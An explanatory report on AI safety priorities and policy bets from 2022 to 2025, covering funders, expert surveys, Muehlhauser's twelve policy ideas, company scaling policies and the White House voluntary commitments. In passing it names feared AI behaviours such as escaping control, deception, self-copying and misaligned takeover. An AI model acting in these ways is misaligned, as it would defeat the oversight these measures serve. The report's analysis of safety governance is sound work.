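# How the near-term AI safety bets of 2022 to 2025 turned out

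## What counted as a bet, and how to tell whether it paid off

In this report, a bet is a project that got priority between 2022 and 2025 because people expected it to cut AI risk a good deal within a few years. A fairly small set of funders, think tanks and researchers made these bets to prevent catastrophes, such as an epidemic engineered with the help of an AI system or people losing control of AI systems altogether. TIME's *The 3 Most Important AI Policy Milestones of 2023* (2023) recounts that in May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of researchers signed a short statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. Governments had suddenly begun to listen, but nobody had much evidence about which measures would help, so people ranked the options and put money, staff and political effort behind the ones near the top.

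### Who did the ranking

Much of the money came from one source, so a change in one organisation's priorities can change what the whole field works on. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, advises the foundation Good Ventures and other donors on which grants to make. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledged that philanthropic funding for AI safety was concentrated in itself and Good Ventures, and it asked other funders to correct its blind spots. It also admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile. Its commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field came to $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected more than $1 billion for 2026, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

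Open Philanthropy also paid for research into the ranking itself. For its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, the think tank Rethink Priorities wrote in October and November 2022 to 229 people whom it thought knowledgeable about the subject, and 107 replied. It asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce AI risk" but broader than a single project. An example would be "get outside testing of models before release". Academics ran surveys too. For *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues questioned 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society.

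Individuals also published lists, such as Luke Muehlhauser's *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023). Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy and sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, an example of how closely funders and companies overlapped. Two years earlier, he had written that it was hard to know which intermediate goals would clearly help. By April 2023 he was willing to name some, but he attached unusually heavy caveats, warning that none had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might turn out to do harm.

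### Why two years or so

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the clearest argument for a short horizon in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), presented to a US Senate subcommittee that July. He measured the power of an AI system, roughly, by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that efficiency doubled every year. Together those rates imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or 30 to 400 times over two years. A law that took two years to write would therefore apply to models very different from any its drafters had seen. Amodei told the senators to set policy for where the technology would be in two to three years.

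Amodei worried most about biology. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI systems could supply the hard-to-find knowledge that a biological attack requires. They found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years. He thought more distant dangers, such as autonomous systems escaping control, were too abstract for legislators to address directly, and suggested they prepare by working on nearer risks first. Fifteen months later, in October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months.

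Politics was a separate reason to hurry. A policy window is a limited period in which governments are unusually willing to act on an issue. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that ChatGPT had opened one in late 2022, but that it had proved too small for the ambitions of the people who tried to use it. Leicht wrote that advocates should if anything have pushed harder if this was their only chance, but that they may have used up goodwill they would need later if there would be others. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, saw a window again and called on Congress in September 2026 to pass mandatory national safety rules. Chris Lehane is OpenAI's head of global affairs, so this is a company's view of its own regulation, but it is some evidence that 2023 was not the last chance.

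### How the ranking worked

The usual method ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability* defines importance roughly as how much better the world would be if people solved the problem, tractability as how solvable it is, and neglectedness as how little effort it already gets. Problems that score well on all three come first. Neglectedness matters because the first million dollars spent on a problem usually buys more than the hundredth.

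Some users have made the scores more exact. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, from a charity that gives career advice, defines tractability as the percentage of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. For an easy problem that might be 10% or more, for a stubborn one 1%. With definitions of this kind the three factors multiply into a single quantity:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

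People often score the factors by feel, without keeping them separate. *The important neglected tractable framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a single fact can count three times. If few people work on a problem, it scores well on neglectedness. It may also score well on importance, because it remains unsolved, and on tractability, because nobody has tried the obvious approaches. AI policy in 2022 was at risk of this triple counting, since hardly anyone had worked on it.

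Funders rely on expected value to choose between grants. This is the probability that a grant succeeds multiplied by the benefit if it does. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* illustrates it with two $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, and the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented. These numbers are not known for real grants, so Coefficient Giving approximates by imagining the best and worst plausible results. It suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic.

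A funder that works like this expects many bets to fail and a few large successes to make up for them, so a list of failures is weak evidence against the method. But the funder could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any run of bad results, unless it wrote down the odds beforehand. Coefficient Giving says that its grant investigators forecast the odds of success and track how the forecasts turn out.

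### Some terms, and the main dates

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and Muehlhauser mentioned defining it by how capable a model is across many tasks or, more simply, by its training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), so officials can measure it without testing what the model can do. American rules have set a threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and European rules have set one at 10^25.

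The evaluations that matter most here test for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can break into computer systems. A pre-deployment evaluation is done before the public gets access to the model. Amodei warned the Senate that the science of testing AI models was in its infancy, and that it was hard for developers to find all of a model's bad behaviours without releasing it widely.

Accounts of the period tend to begin with ChatGPT, whose launch, in the words of Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, "caught the world off-guard". The main events since then:

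- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which gains more than a million users within five days.
- **21 July 2023:** The White House announces voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies.
- **September 2023:** Anthropic adopts a scaling policy, a set of published rules that tie the dangerous abilities of its models to required safeguards.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
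- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **8 December 2023:** European Union negotiators agree on the AI Act.
- **29 September 2024:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill on frontier models.
- **5 November 2024:** Donald Trump wins the US presidential election.
- **December 2025:** President Trump signs an order against state AI laws, Congress having declined to ban them, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* relates.
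- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win both houses of Congress in midterm elections in which, Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports, pro-AI political groups won little for their money.

### Four tests

Whether a bet paid off breaks down into four questions: whether a government or company adopted the measure, whether anyone carried it out, whether it lasted, and whether it reduced risk.

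In a hypothetical case, advocates campaign successfully for a law that requires AI companies to send a ministry the results of tests for dangerous abilities thirty days before releasing a frontier model. Over the next eighteen months, four companies file eleven reports, all on time. Then a newly elected government repeals the law. Researchers later find that the companies had been running the same tests anyway, that the ministry had no power to delay a release, and that no company changed its plans because of a report. The law was adopted and carried out, but it did not last or reduce risk.

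People who study political campaigns have long warned against judging a campaign only by whether its policy is adopted. Teles and Schmitt (2011), in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, treated passing a law as one step in a much longer process. They used the political scientist Eric Patashnik's term "policy durability" for whether a reform lasts. American airline deregulation lasted because it created forces that protected it, while the Tax Reform Act of 1986, though celebrated at the time, was gradually undone.

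A measure has to get through adoption, execution and survival before it can do lasting good, so its chance of success is the product of its chances at each stage. If it has a 50% chance at each, it has a one in eight chance of getting through all three. Someone who judges a law's expected value only by its odds of passing will therefore rank it much too high.

The four answers can differ in other ways. A rule that lasts only two years may still serve its purpose if those happen to be the dangerous years, and people who expected a crisis by 2025 or 2026 had some reason to care less about the long run. A campaign can fail and still help its cause. Teles and Schmitt cite the campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution, which failed but led to court rulings that achieved much of what its supporters wanted. An early success can also backfire by rousing opponents who had not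 been paying attention.

### Why nobody can read off the effect on risk

Anyone with access to the documents can check whether a law passed, whether companies complied and whether it is still in force. It is harder to tell whether a bet reduced risk, because no AI catastrophe of the kind these people feared has happened, and probably none would have happened even if their bets had failed.

A few years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence that a law reduced the risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and a law halves it. The chance of getting through three years safely is then about 97% without the law and 98.5% with it, so three safe years are only about 1.015 times as likely if the law works as they are if it does nothing. A catastrophe would not settle the matter either, since one could still happen under a law that halved the risk.

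Judging a bet also requires estimating the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. In the invented case, the companies would have run the tests anyway, so the law added nothing. Real cases are harder to judge. In December 2024, Leicht doubted that two years of advocacy had much improved the chances of comprehensive safety legislation by 2028. Awareness had grown, but he thought smaller AI accidents would probably have raised it anyway, and the campaigns had left behind an organised and well-funded opposition. If he is right, some bets could even have had a negative effect. This is one policy specialist's judgement, and it can't be checked against what would have happened without the campaigns.

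Comparing campaigns does not solve the problem. Teles and Schmitt compared the campaign for American health care reform, which took decades and led to a law in 2010, with the campaign for a cap on carbon emissions, which lasted more than a decade and never reached the Senate floor. Both had similar strategies and plenty of money. Teles and Schmitt concluded that the difference may have been mainly luck.

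The remaining evidence is indirect. It consists of a company delaying a release or tightening its security, along with some reason to think it would not have done so otherwise. Even sympathetic accounts often don't provide this. Coefficient Giving wrote in 2025 that its experience showed philanthropy could meaningfully reduce the worst risks. Its examples included Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators now use before models are released, and courses that had enrolled more than 4,500 people. These examples are good evidence that people took up the work and used it, but how much safer it made anyone still has to be inferred.

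### Bad decisions and bad luck

A bet that clearly failed may still have been right to make. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984, "A decision is therefore a bet", and he held that one should judge it by the stakes and the odds rather than by the result.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition, and a bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. A replication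 with 692 participants, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), also found the bias.

Results are still evidence, however. Baron and Hershey compare them to cards drawn from a deck whose proportion of red cards is unknown, where each draw helps you estimate that proportion. Over a series of similar decisions, outcomes can show that the decision-maker's odds were wrong. AI policy provides few outcomes, and they are not independent. The November 2024 election changed the prospects of several bets at once. *Have we already lost*, a pessimistic review of the AI safety field from April 2026, says "hard mode" for AI governance began when the early election results came in. Five setbacks that share a cause are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

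*Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* criticises global health and climate funders for failing to allow, in 2023 and 2024, for a roughly 50% chance that Trump would win the election. AI safety funders can be judged the same way. A funder who knew that an executive order had an even chance of being revoked within two years, and backed it because the benefit in the meantime was worth the money, made a reasonable bet and lost. One who never considered the possibility made a mistake, whoever won the election. To tell the two apart, we need to know what odds people had in mind at the time, and they seldom published them. Muehlhauser's list gives no odds for any of its twelve ideas, and Rethink Priorities asked its respondents how they would feel about money going to each goal, not how likely they thought it was to work.

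## What experts ranked highest, 2022 to 2025

The people who ranked AI safety work between 2022 and 2025 asked quite different questions, so readers need to know exactly what each ranking asked about before they can use it. Some experts also appear in more than one ranking.

### A survey from just before ChatGPT

The 107 people who answered the Rethink Priorities survey in late 2022 rated 53 intermediate goals by how they felt about funding them. Each rating combined their views on importance, tractability and neglectedness, so readers can't tell from a low rating which of the three a respondent doubted.

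Respondents also described their "theory of victory", their main plan for how humanity could manage the arrival of transformative AI with lasting good results. Transformative AI is roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Respondents also suggested further goals, estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, and gave a date by which they expected transformative AI.

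The question about plans matters because people with different plans need different things done first. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues argue that the choice of policy objectives depends greatly on people's high-level plans. For example, someone who hopes for an international moratorium on advanced AI needs governments to be able to find large clusters of chips, while someone who hopes that a careful company will stay ahead may care more about protecting that company's models from theft. If both rate the same 53 goals, the average ratings won't match either person's priorities.

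The survey's public announcement gives the sample size, the questions and the definition of an intermediate goal, but no scores or rankings. On its website, Rethink Priorities invited readers to request access to a summary of the results. It expected to approve every request and asked readers to follow its policy on sharing the information. Copies of the Effective Altruism Forum version link directly to a summary. Rethink Priorities staff later used the survey as a main source for a database of policy ideas. The database includes loose scores for impact and feasibility, but one person chose most of them, and access again required approval.

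The survey also went out of date almost immediately, when ChatGPT was released. One of its organisers later commented that this and other events had changed what work was needed, partly by creating opportunities for policy change, and that readers might notice "odd omissions". The organiser still recommended it as an overview for people who already knew the basics, and two training programmes had put it on their reading lists.

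### Twelve ideas for US policy

Muehlhauser published his list on 17 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. He chose policies that he guessed would reduce existential risk from AI on average, allowing for the ways they might go wrong. He did not rank the twelve ideas.

| | Idea | What it would involve | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software export controls | Controls on exporting frontier models, which the law could define by training compute (for example, as much as $1 billion could buy in 2023), and some limits on access through programming interfaces | Slow the spread of the riskiest models, and stop people using their output to train smaller imitations |
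| 2 | Security features on advanced chips | Features that could monitor a chip's activity, limit its use or shut it down remotely | Check compliance with the rules and allow intervention in an emergency |
| 3 | Chip tracking and cluster licences | A record of who holds advanced chips, and a licence for bringing large numbers of them together | Show the government who could train a frontier model |
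| 4 | Licences for frontier models | Tracking of frontier development, and a licence for each developer | Give the government sight of dangerous projects and make other rules enforceable |
| 5 | Information security rules | Strict computer, physical and staff security, including during training | Keep dangerous models from spreading unintentionally |
| 6 | Testing rules | Strict safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor | None stated |
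| 7 | Safety research funding | Money for specific kinds of research on alignment, interpretability and evaluation | Help safety methods catch up with what models can do |
| 8 | Security research funding | Money for defensive information security | Keep dangerous models from spreading unintentionally |
| 9 | Antitrust safe harbour | A narrow legal protection for companies that work together on safety and security | Make useful collaboration more likely |
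| 10 | Incident reporting | Reports of certain accidents to a regulator, many of them confidential | Track harms and near misses |
| 11 | Clearer liability | Rules on when developers pay for concrete harms, including those from negligent security | Give developers a reason to spend more on safety |
| 12 | Rapid shutdown | An off switch for large clusters, such as a power cutoff with no network connection | Stop a dangerous training run in an emergency |

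Muehlhauser spent a good part of the post on caveats. He knew of no idea that anyone had worked out in enough detail for a government to implement immediately, though experts had begun drafting. He explained little of his reasoning and said the post should not convince anyone. Many experts opposed each idea and many supported it. He said some ideas were easier politically than others, without saying which, and that political conditions can change fast. He stressed that he spoke for neither Open Philanthropy nor Anthropic, whose board he sat on without pay or shares.

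A footnote lists the ideas he considered but left out. He had mixed views of the chip export controls that the US imposed in October 2022, although he thought some of his own ideas might depend on them. He had come to weakly oppose subsidies for American chip factories and AI research because they might bring dangerous AI sooner. He thought the world needed global regulation, but he left out new international agreements and institutions because he had seen no proposal that he expected to be both feasible and effective. He also thought it better for the US to act first and then persuade others. He left out laws that would only slow AI down because he thought it more important to be able to slow it during the most dangerous period, which he expected to come later.

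The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the list in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) and objected to several of its ideas. He read the chip security proposal as a plan for total surveillance of computing that would drive much of the activity underground. For ideas 3 to 6, he could not tell how strict a standard Muehlhauser intended or who would apply it. Finally, he complained that nobody had modelled the fears behind the list. This is partly an objection to method, since critics could have checked the list if it had included estimates of how much each policy would reduce the risk.

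### What 51 experts wanted AI companies to do

A few days after Muehlhauser's post, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, began surveying experts on what AI companies themselves should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the full results. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The survey contained 50 statements of the form "AGI labs should do X", 20 of them optional, which respondents rated from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The labs were OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Microsoft and Meta.

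These ratings measure desirability. Respondents could agree with all fifty practices without having to trade one against another. On average, 85.2% of respondents supported each practice, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement, so the useful information is in the differences between practices. The table gives the top three practices and some lower-ranked ones that are relevant to the later bets. The last two columns compare the mean scores from respondents at AI companies with those from the other respondents.

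| Rank | Practice | Agree | Mean | Company staff | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess risks before deployment | 98.0% | 1.90 | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| 2 | Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | 98.0% | 1.88 | 1.92 | 1.91 |
| 3 | Commission outside audits before deployment | 98.0% | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| 16 | Pause development if a model is dangerous enough | 92.2% | 1.61 | 1.36 | 1.91 |
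| 25 | Build up to military-grade information security | 88.2% | 1.40 | 1.28 | 1.59 |
| 43 | Register large training runs with a government | 78.4% | 1.06 | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| 46 | Notify a government before deployment | 72.5% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.23 |
| 48 | Let other labs' researchers examine a model before deployment | 59.0% | 0.72 | 1.22 | 0.25 |
| 49 | Avoid releasing models far ahead of existing ones | 56.8% | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
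| 50 | Notify other labs before deployment | 42.1% | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Telling other companies about a coming release was the only practice without majority support. Avoiding jumps in capability drew the most disagreement, at 16.2%. Measures involving a government had relatively low support, though most respondents still favored them. Schuett and colleagues guessed that respondents were unsure which government body should register training runs, since the statement mentioned only an "appropriate state actor".

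People from AI companies supported the fifty practices more strongly overall (mean 1.54) than academics (1.16) or people from civil society (1.36). But they were less supportive of pausing, registering training runs and notifying governments, the practices in the table that would most restrict a company or expose its plans to officials. None of these differences on individual practices was statistically significant, and only 25 respondents worked at AI companies. The differences are still notable because these companies would have to carry out the practices.

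Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement. Almost anyone can accept that a company should pause if it finds "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, because the statement leaves open what is sufficient, who decides and how long the pause lasts. They wrote that much more work was needed on what a company should do after a dangerous result. Scaling policies were an attempt to decide this in advance, and Anthropic adopted the first one four months later. None of the fifty statements proposed such a policy, but when respondents could name missing practices, one proposed that labs set out "red lines" in advance, and another wanted labs to evaluate models during training and be ready to stop.

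Schuett and colleagues admitted that their sample probably favoured experts they already knew, and they recommended that future surveys include people from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. Of the 33 respondents they named, eleven worked at Google DeepMind. The respondents also included Muehlhauser and his colleague Holden Karnofsky, whose essays set out the strategic view behind the twelve ideas. Agreement between Muehlhauser's list and the survey is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

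### The plan of 2024

By mid-2024, many people in the field shared a three-step plan. An AI safety researcher who had believed in it wrote it down in early 2026.

The first step was to gain time. The preferred method was if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a stated safety measure, or to stop, if a model shows a stated dangerous ability. Scaling policies consist largely of such promises. A less popular alternative was for one developer to get far enough ahead that it could spend months on safety before rivals caught up.

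The second step was to build AI systems good enough to speed up research, and to get useful work out of them safely. The methods only had to work on models that could make researchers two or three times as productive, not on much more powerful systems. In the third step, people would use this extra labour to find technical and political solutions for the systems that came next. The researcher recalled that this step had received the least thought, and that many people hoped to improvise.

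The plan's supporters believed that nobody could halt AI development in the near future, but that companies and governments might accept a halt once the danger was plain. They also thought that humans could not solve the alignment problem in time without help from AI. They expected that they could describe research problems clearly enough for AI systems to work on them, even if the systems were good only at tasks whose results people could easily check.

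In practice this meant putting a great deal into Anthropic, as a place to do research and pioneer voluntary commitments, and steering talented people into evaluations. The plan depended on evaluations because a company cannot keep a promise to stop at a dangerous ability unless it can detect that ability, and because alarming test results might persuade politicians to act. The remaining effort went into ways of aligning or controlling existing models, and into early research on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) that AI systems might later continue.

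The plan ranks projects by their place in a sequence, so a project can be valuable mainly because a later one needs it. The plan fails if any step fails, and its supporters did not publish odds for each step. The account of the plan also has limits. Its author wrote it two years later, after several setbacks, and one reader objected that it described the plan of people around Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, while others in the field were working on different plans.

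### Asking again in 2024 and 2025

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., November 2024) came closer to measuring effectiveness. The survey went to 303 experts, and 76 replied. They rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures, all of which developers of large general-purpose models could take, would effectively reduce four systemic risks, including harmful bias and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. They could also mark a measure as not yet technically feasible. The survey was timely for the European Union, which had to produce guidance for developers under its AI Act by May 2025.

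Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well. This makes the answers easier to interpret, because they leave out doubts about whether a measure would be adopted or carried out properly. When the experts picked their ten best measures, 64% included outside audits, 45% included thresholds for intolerable risk (limits a developer must not cross), and only 18% included registering large training runs in advance. Outside audits had also done much better than registration in the GovAI survey eighteen months earlier.

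The ranking with the most explicit method covered research only. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 did so. For each area, respondents stated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with two claims. The claim about importance was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The claim about tractability was that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey team then multiplied the two averages:

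promise = importance × tractability, with a maximum of 25

Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers followed at 20.22, then tests for deception and related behaviour at 20.19. Monitoring of AI agents scored 19.70 and tests of hacking ability 19.13. Six of the top ten areas aimed to improve tests for dangerous abilities. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability, including protecting a model's files from theft and detecting information a model contains but does not output. A funder with more money or patience could reasonably prioritize those eight.

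These scores are imprecise. Only three people rated the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. If one of them had rated the area's importance one point lower, its score would have fallen to about 18.8 and its rank from second to below fifth. O'Brien and colleagues advised readers to treat the results as a rough indication. They had recruited mainly people who had published on the areas in question and encouraged them to rate only what they knew, which makes the scores better informed but lets specialists endorse their own field. The scores also don't estimate harm prevented per dollar, because someone who strongly agrees that an area would "significantly" reduce risk gives it a 5 whether they expect a moderate or an enormous reduction.

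O'Brien and colleagues excluded governance and policy, so respondents could not compare a better biological test with a law requiring companies to use it. Other researchers ranked AI risks instead. *Prioritization of risks from artificial intelligence* describes a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in several rounds, in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks in late 2025. They also estimated the chances of catastrophe by 2030 under "pragmatic mitigations". Such estimates help show which problems are worst, but a funder choosing a project also needs to know how much the project would change those problems.

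By February 2026, the priorities of at least one influential group had moved towards politics. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 59 people attending a private conference said where the field should put more resources. Each could choose up to three of 14 kinds of work for significant extra investment, and the most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%. Because the question was about extra resources, this low score may mean only that technical work already had plenty. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of misaligned AI taking over, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

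Several readers disputed the word "leaders". One argued that the organisers had invited people who broadly shared an outlook and whose views covered perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. The same reader objected that the organisers had recommended essays promoting some of the causes that then scored well. An organiser agreed that the event selected for concern about existential risk but doubted that the essays had swayed many people, since attendees had probably already thought about the questions.

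### Where the five later bets appear

Experts did not rate most of the bets in this report in the form they later took. Muehlhauser's list and the GovAI survey came out before the White House commitments, the first scaling policy and the first safety institutes, so they could cover only the individual measures that later became part of them. The table shows the items closest to these bets.

| Later bet | Muehlhauser, April 2023 | Schuett and colleagues, spring 2023 | *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, November 2024 |
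|---|---|---|---|
| Company promises to governments | Missing; he also left out international agreements | No statement about promises; notifying a government before deployment came 46th | Outside its scope, because respondents assumed legal duties |
| Company scaling policies | Missing | Dangerous-capability tests came 2nd and pausing 16th, but as separate practices | 45% chose thresholds for intolerable risk |
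| Rules triggered by training compute | Present: a compute threshold in idea 1, with licences in ideas 3 and 4 | Registering large training runs came 43rd | 18% chose registering large training runs |
| Government safety institutes | Missing; idea 6 calls for an independent auditor and idea 7 for research funding | Outside audits came 3rd, with no mention of a government body to do them | 64% chose outside audits |
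| State frontier-model bills | No mention of state law, though a state could enact ideas 5, 6, 10 and 11 | Outside its scope, because the statements concerned company practice | No separate rating for laws passed by US states |

Scaling policies rose furthest. In spring 2023 at most one or two respondents suggested them, and a year later they were central to the plan for buying time. Survey results also depend on how the survey divides up a subject, as training compute shows. Experts ranked registration of large training runs near the bottom, but a compute threshold can also determine which companies a testing or security rule covers, so someone might have little enthusiasm for a register and still want a threshold in every law.

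The rankings were a much better guide to which safety measures to pursue than to who should impose them. Outside testing ranked near the top in both 2023 and 2024. A company could promise it, Congress or a state could require it, and a government institute could carry it out. These routes differ in how likely they are to be adopted and in how they can fail. A company can rewrite its policy, a governor can veto a bill, and a new president can revoke an order. None of the published questions covered the relative chances of these routes, so an advocate who accepted every ranking would still have had to guess which one to take.

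## Company promises to governments and at summits, 2023 to 2026

Asking companies for promises was the quickest way for governments to act on AI safety, because it required no legislation. The White House had its first set of promises by July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT came out. Over the next three years, governments obtained several more sets, most of them at international summits on AI.

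### Eight promises to the White House

The first seven companies to sign the voluntary commitments to the White House were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. All sixteen made essentially the same eight promises, which fill a three-page document. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored how much evidence each company had published that it was keeping its promises.

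| | Promise | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test models for dangerous abilities and social harms, using both staff and outside experts ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| 2 | Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| 3 | Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 17% |
| 4 | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 34% |
| 5 | Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
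| 6 | Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | 64% |
| 7 | Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| 8 | Use AI on society's greatest problems, and help people learn about it | 35% |

The promises covered less than the announcement suggested. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any released at the time. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

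The White House created no way to check whether companies kept their promises. Only the sixth promise required them to publish anything, and there was no penalty for breaking any of them. The promises were also too vague to check easily. For example, companies promised to "protect children" and to empower their safety teams, without saying how much would be enough. Nobody withdrew the promises after Biden left office, though his executive order on AI was revoked.

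### What the companies could show

Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as "Does the company have a programme to detect insider threats?" They based each indicator on a passage from the original document. For each of the 16 companies, they searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two people independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

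The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which matters a good deal for extreme risks because a thief could run the model without its developer's safeguards. The average score for this promise is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which the text lists among eleven companies with no evidence of keeping the promise, while the score table gives it full marks.

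Companies also did poorly on other promises relevant to catastrophes. Seven showed that they tested their models internally, and eight showed that they used outside testers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered every danger on the White House list, which included biological weapons, hacking and models copying themselves. They were also the only two with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government. In the GovAI survey of spring 2023, company staff had been notably unenthusiastic about notifying governments before a release.

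A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may have broken the promise, or kept it without saying so. Companies sometimes have good reason to say nothing, since a detailed account of how they guard their weights could help a thief. The low security score therefore doesn't show that security was poor.

Some scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies received the full score for marking AI-generated audio and images, but only eight of the 16 made models that produce either. The others received it because they had nothing to mark. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

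The study also can't show what companies would have done without the promises, because it did not score their practices before July 2023 or compare them with similar companies that never signed. All 16 reported what their models could do, for instance, but a company selling a model would do that anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, although both had more than fifteen months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's existing business better, in which case much of what the scores measure was already happening.

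Information sharing has developed somewhat since the study's cut-off. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced in 2025 that members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says the Forum reported successful sharing in February 2026 but did not say which companies had shared what. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of dangerous incidents or abilities.

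Wang and colleagues recommended that future promises come with a public progress report, perhaps after six months. The G7 group of wealthy democracies began something similar in February 2025, a detailed voluntary questionnaire with published answers. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had answered it. Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had not, though all three are based in G7 countries.

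### Bletchley and Seoul

The summits began with a narrow subject. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, as a conversation about the existential risks of frontier AI. Total Telecom reports that 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration there, agreeing to build a shared scientific understanding of AI safety risks and to develop policies based on those risks, including better tests and more openness from frontier developers.

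Four leading developers also agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. Such testing was close to the top of the experts' lists. But according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's new safety institute the promised access.

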